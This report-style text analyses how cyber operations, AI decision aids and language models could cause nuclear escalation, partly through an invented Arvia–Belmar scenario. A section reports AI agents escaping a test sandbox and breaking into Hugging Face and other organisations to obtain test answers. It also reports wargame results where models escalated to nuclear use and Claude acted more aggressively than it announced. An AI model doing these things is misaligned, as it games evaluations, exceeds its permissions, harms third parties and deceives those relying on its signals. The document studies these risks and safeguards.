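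Cyber operations may give leaders a way to avoid using force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. Jensen and Valeriano call this response an offramp in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They also surveyed 1,000 people in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel, about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that respondents with a cyber option tended not to choose military force. In a separate survey of 800 people, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18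 per cent wanted to escalate with offensive action.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan attribute some of this restraint to secrecy. If the public does not know about an attack, or the attacker can plausibly deny it, leaders have time to calm down. Hidden access is also valuable for spying, which gives a state a reason not to waste it on sabotage.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder. Many small responses would be consistent with the record of cyber operations, which have almost never led to war.

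The record also comes mostly from periods when the countries involved were not fighting each other. Healey and Jervis (2020) think cyber operations have worked as a pressure-release valve since the Cold War, but that their effect depends on relations between the states and could change quickly. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza from which it said Hamas was running cyberattacks. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes, so the bombing was not a new kind of action between them. It still fits poorly with the idea that hacking stays separate from violence, and it suggests that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a war between Arvia and Belmar.

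### Does it matter that the weapon was a computer?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack by its effects or by the weapon. In their experiment, almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market each read about an attack on American infrastructure. They described the study for Good Authority and published it in full in 2019. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) sets out nine versions of an attack on a power plant, combining three types of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three results (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

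When the attack killed thousands of people, support for retaliatory airstrikes was as follows:

| Weapon used in the attack | Support for airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

The means of attack therefore affected the answers even when the harm was the same. Kreps and Schneider report that support for retaliation was significantly lower after cyberattacks, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If they divided respondents evenly among nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, and the margin of error on the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks would be roughly 12 points.

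Respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may have doubted that anyone could identify the attacker. *Responding to Uncertainty* says the reason remains unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

Deaths still strongly affect public support for retaliation. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks and found that reports of lethal cyberattacks increased demands for military retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported retaliation in kind. Their respondents treated billions of dollars in damage much like several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

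Support of 42 per cent is lower than 55 per cent, but it does not guarantee peace, because a president who wanted to bomb the country responsible for thousands of deaths would still start with the support of about two people in five. These surveys also measure public reactions to hypothetical attacks, and officials may learn of an intrusion into a missile-warning network that the public never hears about.

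The same attitude is also a concern, because leaders may find it easier to authorise an attack that seems mild to the public. In a survey experiment by Sukin, Americans preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon, even when casualties and effectiveness were the same.

### Will the pattern hold for AI agents?

The studies mostly concern operations that people planned and ran, but some of the reasons for restraint should still apply when AI agents run the operations. As with AI-assisted targeting, a faster attack does not by itself force a faster response, so a government that loses tax records to an AI agent can usually still wait a week before responding.

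The number of operations is a bigger worry. Suppose each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of provoking a military response. Over 300 operations, there is a 74 per cent chance that none does, and researchers would reasonably describe the record as calm. If cheap AI agents increased the number to 10,000, about ten operations would provoke a military response. The risk per operation might fall, because AI defenders could stop more intrusions before they did any harm, but nobody has enough data yet to say which effect will be larger.

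Slow preparation, as in the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, also limited what states attempted. AI agents might shorten this preparation considerably, though an attacker would still have to learn how a particular grid worked without being detected. Human operators usually chose their targets, but an agent that searches widely for a way in may reach a system that nobody in its own government meant to touch, most worryingly a nuclear one.

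### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

Lonergan and Lonergan make their main exception to their reassuring conclusion for nuclear command and control. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that a rival would want to break into these systems to gather intelligence in peacetime and to support counterforce attacks in wartime. An intruder in the dispatch network might follow Belmar's launchers without the gaps that satellites leave. Belmar could respond by keeping no exact record of their positions, or by planting a false one.

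In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) describes how the victim of such spying could mistake it for an attack. A spy and a saboteur both have to get into the network and stay hidden. Leaders may have to decide how to respond before engineers have worked out what the code does. Even if the code can only copy files, someone could install something destructive through the same security hole until engineers close that hole.

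Attackers may also put malware in place years before they intend to use it. Belmar could therefore find malware in its command network before anyone had used it. Malware meant for conventional military systems could also spread to nuclear systems by accident. According to SIPRI (2026), further entanglement of the two appears inevitable, which would make such accidents more likely.

A government might conclude that it was under attack when no intruder existed. A failed chip like the one that caused the American alarms of 1980 could look like sabotage, and the technicians responsible for it would have a motive to blame hackers. If Belmar believes that Arvia's hackers are good enough to leave no trace, a search that finds nothing will not reassure it. Its suspicion could persist indefinitely, whereas a false missile alarm ends when no missiles arrive.

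There is also little agreement about how serious such an intrusion is. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2020) lists cyber operations against nuclear command and control among those with an uncertain place on the escalation ladder. Acton notes that American policy explicitly included the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. An Arvian spy might think of an intrusion as routine while Belmar considered it close to war.

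### A weapon that nobody can test or display

Malware for Belmar's command network has to fit that network's equipment and software. Arvia cannot test it there without risking discovery, after which Belmar would fix the flaw the malware exploits. Arvia can test the malware on a replica, but the replica will contain only what Arvia's spies have learned. The malware may fail when Arvia needs it, or damage a connected system that the spies missed.

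Belmar also has more than one way to send an order. If it has four, and Arvia has an independent 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all four is only about 66 per cent. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful and thinks an attack could at best delay a launch. But a delay might give Arvia time to destroy more launchers.

Secrecy creates another problem, which is central to Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. A nuclear missile remains terrifying after the enemy has seen it, so the Soviet Union could parade missiles through Red Square without making them much less useful. Showing strength helps deterrence because it lets both sides judge what they would lose in a war. Revealing malware, however, can make it useless. If Arvia gave Belmar enough detail to prove that it could block a launch order, Belmar could use that detail to repair its network, but if Arvia kept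 the threat vague, Belmar might take it for a bluff.

Suppose a crisis begins after Arvia has secretly installed the malware. Belmar thinks its orders will get through, so it stands firm. Arvia thinks they probably won't, so it makes greater demands. Each expects the other to back down, and Arvia cannot correct Belmar's mistake without losing its advantage.

The argument depends on how much Arvia trusts an untested weapon. Even a 66 per cent chance of success leaves a one in three chance that Belmar's order gets through, which should frighten any president. But *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 wargame study, found that overconfidence in cyber exploits encouraged players to pursue more aggressive counterforce campaigns. The study describes this as a greater danger than the vulnerable side's response, which was to delegate launch authority in advance or turn to automation. Players do not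 face real retaliation, so the study is better evidence that such overconfidence occurs than of how often presidents would act on it.

Acton worries most about what happens when a victim finds or suspects an intrusion. Gartzke and Lindsay think an undiscovered intrusion is more insidious, because the victim doesn't know that its deterrent is weaker than it believes. If it knew, it might choose to compromise. Both dangers can arise in the same crisis, since hidden access can make Arvia bolder at the start and its discovery can frighten Belmar later.

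### One discovery, seen from both sides

Suppose Arvia and Belmar are at war over the island. An engineer in Belmar finds unfamiliar code in the network that carries orders to its missile launchers. Arvia's intelligence service put the code there two years earlier to get early warning of any launch. The code can copy messages but cannot block them.

Belmar's engineers need a week to establish this, but its leaders meet that evening. The leaders decide to remove the code and send the launchers out of their garrisons, and both decisions are defensible.

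| Event | What Belmar knows | What Arvia knows |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer finds the code | Someone can read its launch orders and may be able to block them | Nothing unusual has happened |
| Belmar removes the code | It has closed one hole and may have missed others | Its best source has gone silent |
| Belmar disperses its launchers | They are now safer from a first strike | The launchers are moving, and it can no longer read their orders |

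Arvia's analysts had put the chance that Belmar was preparing a nuclear attack at 1 per cent before their source went silent. They think the source would go silent 80 per cent of the time if Belmar were preparing an attack and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so their estimate rises to about 7 per cent. Belmar has also dispersed its launchers, which they think it would do 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If they treat the dispersal as separate evidence, their estimate rises to 42 per cent.

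That would be a serious mistake, because the discovery of the code could have caused both the silence and the dispersal. Suppose Belmar would disperse its launchers 70 per cent of the time after finding an intruder, even if it had no plan to attack. The estimate should then rise only to about 9 per cent. The analysts need to know that the code existed and that Belmar may have found it to make this correction. If the intelligence service has kept its operation secret from them, they are likely to reach the higher figure.

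Arvia could explain that the code was only for spying, but it would have to admit the intrusion and ask Belmar to trust its word during a war. Belmar would have no quick way to check the claim.

Belmar might have done better to leave the code in place for a few days and watch it. Arvia was using the code to confirm that nobody had ordered a launch, so removing it took away a source of reassurance. But Belmar could not have known that on Monday evening, and leaving a possible weapon inside its command network would have been very risky.

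### Hacking that no government ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing their hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack it.

Hugging Face had already informed the police and disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI publicly explained the intrusion ten days after it began. The agents had also used other people's accounts, including one as a relay, so an investigator who followed the trail might first have reached an account holder who knew nothing about the attack.

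OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July.

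Attribution usually means finding whoever ran the operation and inferring what they wanted. With a runaway agent, investigators could identify the source correctly and still badly misjudge the intent. Suppose Belmar traces an intruder in its missile-warning network to a data centre in Arvia. The agent came from a private company's test, and Arvia's government learned of it from Belmar's accusation. The government's honest denial would sound the same as a lie, since a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The real incidents of 2026 would make that excuse more believable.

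The companies' records give some reason for optimism. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so an owner with good logs can sometimes trace an incident quickly once it looks. But both companies came forward in peacetime, about civilian victims. If the agent belonged to an Arvian weapons contractor, Arvia could support its denial by showing Belmar the logs, though this would reveal how its own hacking tools work.

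## Step seven: check how leaders and AI advisers react to doubtful information

Suppose the president of Belmar learns that someone in Arvia has broken into Belmar's missile-warning network, and Arvia's government denies sending the intruder. One adviser says, "Arvia is inside our warning system." Another says, "Someone is reading our data, we don't know who, and the missiles still work." Both statements could be true, but the first is much more likely to lead to a military response.

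A decision-support system can make the same kind of difference. It selects which reports reach the president, shortens them, attaches confidence scores and lists options. If three of the four options are strikes and none is to wait for the radar, the list may contribute to a war even if the sensor is accurate. An analyst therefore needs to know what the system tends to advise and how people treat that advice.

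### Who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a person or an AI, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether it was right.

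Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

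Soldiers may behave differently from civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier study. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

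The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had completed its testing (8.5 per cent of rounds, against 4.6 per cent). Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was wrong as often as the other one. A contractor's exaggerated test results could mislead careful officers in the same way.

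Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. But people do sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

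A very reliable system can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a warning system has been right for ten years, its users may therefore give it little scrutiny when it fails.

### Trust that runs ahead of performance, then behind it

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how trust in a technology may change over time. At first people think it works better than it does, which leads to automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, there is a trust gap, in which people trust the technology less than they should even as it keeps improving. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating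 rifles were already mature. With enough experience, people's trust comes close to matching the technology's actual performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

Suppose Belmar buys software that labels each alarm "attack" or "sensor fault". In its first year the software is right 80 per cent of the time, but the crew thinks the figure is 95 per cent and passes on a false "attack" label without checking it. Five years later the software is right 95 per cent of the time, but after an embarrassing failure the crew thinks the figure is only 80 per cent, ignores a correct "sensor fault" label and wakes the president.

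Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for strategic stability, and suggests that a small trust gap might even be a useful safeguard in missile warning. The three stages are only a rough sketch, and some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the early hype. The last stage also depends on feedback. Belmar's crew can learn how the software handles false alarms, but without a real attack they cannot learn how often it would miss one. Each major update could make some of the crew's experience outdated.

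### What language models advise

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which a language model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes.

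Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think simple instructions can control how much language models escalate. They reran the neutral version of the game with a small model, Mistral 7B, playing ten games for each set of instructions. Telling each nation to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from about six across the ten games to none. The advice is clearly easy to steer, but an aide who wanted a tougher answer could presumably get one just as easily. The gentler advice may not have been better, because the game did not measure whether nations achieved their goals.

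In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games across seven crisis scenarios. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

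At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, mostly in limited strikes on military targets. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level the other two times. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time.

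Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six games without a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

Payne also looked for deception. Every turn, each model announced an action and then chose one, and the two could differ. Gemini's choices matched its announcements 50 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and GPT-5.2's 75 per cent. Claude's mismatches followed a pattern, which suggests they were more than inconsistency. At low levels of conflict, its choices matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the highest levels, 60 per cent of its choices went further than it had announced, and none fell short. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's announcements early in a crisis would have been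 badly misled later.

### Did the games push the models towards nuclear use?

The game's scenarios and rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Under the rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, so a side that made a concession lost it. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon. A side could even win with an all-out nuclear attack, provided its opponent did not launch one in the same turn.

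Payne answers a narrower objection, that Cold War details in the scenarios led the models to act out history. The models played both sides and behaved very differently when given the same text, so the text alone cannot explain their choices. This defends the comparison between models well but does little to support the 95 per cent figure, because models can escalate at different speeds even in a game that rewards escalation. In Payne's favour, nuclear use also occurred outside the most loaded scenarios. The only game without it was one in which GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about alliances.

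*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether loaded wording changes models' choices. It gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, with each of the nine nuclear-armed states as the decision-maker. The models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent. Some versions of the scenarios added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the share of nuclear answers by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

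Loaded wording alone therefore seems too weak to explain Payne's result. The number of decisions explains some of it. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games that long would include it. The scoring may explain much of the rest. Payne could test this by rerunning the games with a heavy penalty for nuclear use.

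Jensen and colleagues also put each question to each model five times. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president who asked only once would see a firm recommendation, with no sign that the next answer might differ. The five options did not include asking for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful report.

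The language used for the analysis can also change an AI adviser's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching always won, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Five models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

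Touchent then kept the prompt in English but added an instruction about which language to use for the analysis. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to write all its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent when told to write it in Japanese. With 30 runs for each version, that gap is too large to be chance. An official who changed such an instruction to make a report easier to read could change the advice without realising it.

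GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and the results vary enormously:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions with no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game it could lose on a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, with victory certain after a launch | 93–100% of runs |

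The rows count different things, because a game contains many choices and an answer contains only one. Even so, they make it hard to say that GPT-5.2 has a single tendency to escalate. A model's restraint in one test is also weak evidence that it will show restraint in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' 76 scenarios, but if those count as independent trials, its true rate of choosing it could still be about 4 per cent. The next version, Sonnet 4.6, launched in 97 per cent of Touchent's English runs in which it was losing.

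### What human players do

None of these experiments tested whether a human leader would follow the model's advice. The aircraft experiments studied people receiving advice, but the advice was about simple pictures. There is still little evidence on whether a model's recommendation would change a president's decision in a nuclear crisis.

Wargames with human players give some idea of how people behave without such an adviser. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports on a wargame that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with 580 players. Its main warning is about overconfident attackers, as discussed under cyber operations. Players who feared that their own nuclear command network was vulnerable did not generally rush to strike first, which suggests that doubt about one's own systems need not cause panic.

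Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared human experts with models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decision or had the model write out the team's discussion first. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly engaged with one another. The models also failed to reflect differences in players' backgrounds and preferences. A government that used a simulated committee to check its plans might therefore get several versions of one opinion, without the arguments that can change minds in a real meeting.

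### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation may also change how believable leaders find a threat. If Russia threatens a nuclear attack that would lead to its own destruction, an opponent can reasonably expect the Russian president to hold back at the last moment. An automatic launch system would remove the president's chance to do so.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

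The survey respondents read that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to take Russia's word for it. Even seeing the software would not prove that Russia had connected it to any missiles. This makes the threat easier to doubt in practice than in a survey. Some leaders might still be tempted to make such a threat to protect an invasion, whereas the usual explanation for the Soviet Perimeter system is that it protected a vulnerable arsenal.

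The system would also have to determine whether NATO had intervened. A Russian general might question a strange radar track near the border, but the software would treat any track that met the programmed condition as an intervention. If there were 50 border incidents in a week and the software wrongly classified one in 1,000 as an intervention, the chance of a mistaken launch that week would be about 5 per cent. Automation could make the threat more persuasive, but it could also make a doubtful report far more dangerous.

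### Fabricated video, audio and images

False information can also reach leaders through television and their own phones. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Much of the other false material did not require AI. People shared video-game footage as real air combat, and Indian television channels reported a naval attack on Karachi that never happened.

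These fakes reached the public, but there is much less evidence that they affected military decisions. Pakistan's commanders knew how many jets they had lost, and India's knew where their navy was. There is no public evidence that either government chose a target or delayed the ceasefire of 10 May because of a fabricated clip. Public anger may have made restraint harder, but real deaths and missile strikes were already causing plenty of it.

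Senior officials sometimes fall for fakes. Five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had praised Pakistan's air force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that the front page carrying the praise was fake. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the matter ended there.

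A more serious case came in November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai. A caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Dawn reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about 24 hours. India denied that its minister had made the call. The caller did this without AI, and voice-cloning software would make a similar call easier.

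The phone call was probably more dangerous than the video because it concerned India's intentions. A government can check a report about its own jets within minutes, but no sensor can show what a foreign minister has decided, so it has to ask the other government and trust the answer. Public fakes about a leader's own orders are easier to correct. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. He quickly posted a denial, and there was no sign that Ukrainian forces obeyed the fake.

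### How to design a useful test

Suppose Belmar wants to know how its duty officers would react to an AI system's report of a missile launch. It could give them simulated reports and vary three things independently:

| What varies | One version | Other version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the report | A real launch | A sensor fault | Whether officers can tell them apart |
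| Time allowed | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | Whether haste causes errors |
| Stated confidence | 60 per cent | 95 per cent | Whether the score sways officers when the evidence is the same |

This gives eight combinations. The experimenters should record false alarms and missed attacks separately, because an officer who rejects every report would never raise a false alarm but would miss every real attack. They should also let officers ask for more data, and record each request. Some officers should see the same evidence without any AI advice, so that the experimenters can tell whether the advice helped.

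The order of the reports matters as well. If half of them are wrong, officers will soon become suspicious, but they may not suspect a system they have trusted for years. A more realistic test would give officers a long run of correct advice and then one convincing mistake.

Belmar would need hundreds of officers. Suppose it expects 18 per cent of them to act on a false report when they have 2 minutes, and 8 per cent when they have 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 180 officers with each time limit, or 360 who see the false report. It would need a similar number to measure a similar difference in missed attacks. Few countries have that many people with experience of missile warning. Cadets or civilians could fill the remaining places, but Kahn and colleagues' results suggest that they may react differently.

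Language models are far easier than people to test in large numbers. Experimenters should repeat each question, vary the wording and language, and include "wait" and "ask for more data" among the options. They should then show human participants the model's advice and check whether it changes what they do. Like other simulations, these tests are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain.

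Fear is the hardest thing to reproduce in an exercise, because officers who know they are being tested do not believe their families may die within half an hour. Belmar could hide the test by sending false reports through the live warning system, but that would risk repeating the false alarm of 1979, which also began with a simulated attack.

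## Step eight: choose safeguards that fit the kind of error

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so safeguards against nuclear errors have to work before anyone acts. In a conventional war, an army can also rely on finding and fixing its mistakes. For example, a commander can halt software that is picking the wrong artillery targets. Correcting mistakes this way usually takes fewer resources than preventing them.

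### Errors that nobody can undo

Suppose Belmar's leaders will not consider retaliation until two kinds of sensor have reported an attack. The rule protects against one faulty sensor, provided the two don't share a flaw, but it adds several minutes' delay and requires paying for a second system. Arvia could also destroy the radar first, leaving the satellites' report unconfirmed. If Belmar treated the loss of the radar as confirmation, a stray conventional bomb could help to justify a nuclear launch. A backup radar would be safer than that, but it is expensive.

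Leaders can also give themselves more time. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Belmar could decide to wait until a warhead explodes before retaliating, which would remove most of the danger from false alarms. It would have to accept losing many weapons, and perhaps its president, so this suits only a state with forces that would survive and still receive orders. Storing warheads away from their missiles adds hours or days, but in a crisis both sides might rush to reattach the warheads, and each would see the other doing it.

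Human authority over nuclear use protects against software that launches by itself. Under a US Defense Department definition from 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can only stop an attack the weapon has started. Kimball would reinforce human authority with "firebreaks". For example, software that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the launch system, so a wrong output could not launch a weapon. Kimball would also keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. Firebreaks slow a response, so a government that fears a sudden attack may reject them.

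A proposal in War on the Rocks would go beyond promises of human oversight and set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, borrowing from the regulation of civil nuclear power. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states kept its risk to 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 11,000 a year. Proving directly that a state had met the limit would take about 300,000 years without an accident, so engineers would have to estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. They could easily overlook ways for several parts to fail together. The method is more useful for comparing two designs, such as a warning centre with and without a new AI tool.

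### How a fail-safe review works

A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives examples of the safeguards involved: coded locks, physical switches that prevent detonation, and a rule that no single person can launch a weapon.

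An official with authority over the whole nuclear force has to order the review. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* explains that in the United States, a law passed by Congress in 2022 required the secretary of defense to charter one. The reviewers need security clearances and enough independence to report bad news. They can then list every system that informs, commands or protects the weapons, trace how a fault or an intruder in each could lead to nuclear use, and propose repairs to officials who can fund them. The American review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

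Even listing the systems is a large job. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A hundred systems make 4,950 pairs, and a fault may appear only when two of them interact. Checking them can still uncover serious weaknesses. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that in the 1990s the Pentagon found one that might have let hackers take over a naval transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines.

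In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of reviews that account for AI. NTI wants governments to find out where AI already influences nuclear decisions, including through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It also wants them to reconsider earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology.

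In Belmar, such a review might find that two officers who should check each other now read summaries from the same language model. The two-person rule would still be in force but would have lost much of its value. The reviewers might also learn that the supplier updates the model every month, so January's tests are weak evidence about the version in use in June.

A government can do all this without a treaty or a rival's consent. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement published by the European Leadership Network, makes this case. Its signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief. But reviewers may face the same obstacles to learning that Sagan found in American nuclear forces, and a secret review does little to reassure a rival. Even if Belmar announced who led its review, Arvia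 could not tell whether anyone had repaired the faults.

### Errors that people can correct

Staged deployment means giving a system to a few units before the rest. Suppose new targeting software picks a wrong target 2 per cent of the time. If the first units use it for 100 strikes, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one error appears, and an average of two strikes will hit the wrong target. If the whole army uses it for 5,000 strikes before anyone checks the results, the average rises to 100 wrong strikes. To be even more cautious, the army could first run the software alongside human analysts without acting on its output. But delaying full use gives up some military advantage and gives the enemy time to study the system and adapt to it.

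Logs record what data the software received, which version was running, what it recommended and who approved the action. Without them, an army may fix the wrong fault after an accident. Detailed logs are also a valuable target for spies. They help only if somebody reads them, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins showed.

Incident reporting reveals near misses that leave no wreckage to investigate. In American civil aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An army could set up a similar system, although some people would use it to escape blame. The army would also need an official with the budget and the duty to act on reports, or known problems could go unrepaired, as the Patriot's did before 2003.

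Being able to halt a system limits how far an error spreads. In the earlier Arvia example, with 500 targets a day, stopping the strikes in ten minutes instead of six hours would reduce the extra attacks from 125 to three or four. But halting an air-defence system during a raid might kill the troops it protects, and an enemy who learned what triggers a halt could cause one. Crews therefore need to practise working without the software.

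### Errors that an opponent causes

Before relying on a classifier, Arvia can pay a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to try to fool it. Suppose the team builds 20 kinds of decoy and five of them work. Engineers retrain the classifier until it recognises all 20, but that doesn't show how it will handle a new kind. The team should build a new batch after each repair, and Arvia should record how many fool the classifier and how long they took to make. A red team takes up skilled people's time, and its list of the classifier's weaknesses would be valuable to a spy. The team may also think too much like its own side and miss something that Belmar's engineers might try.

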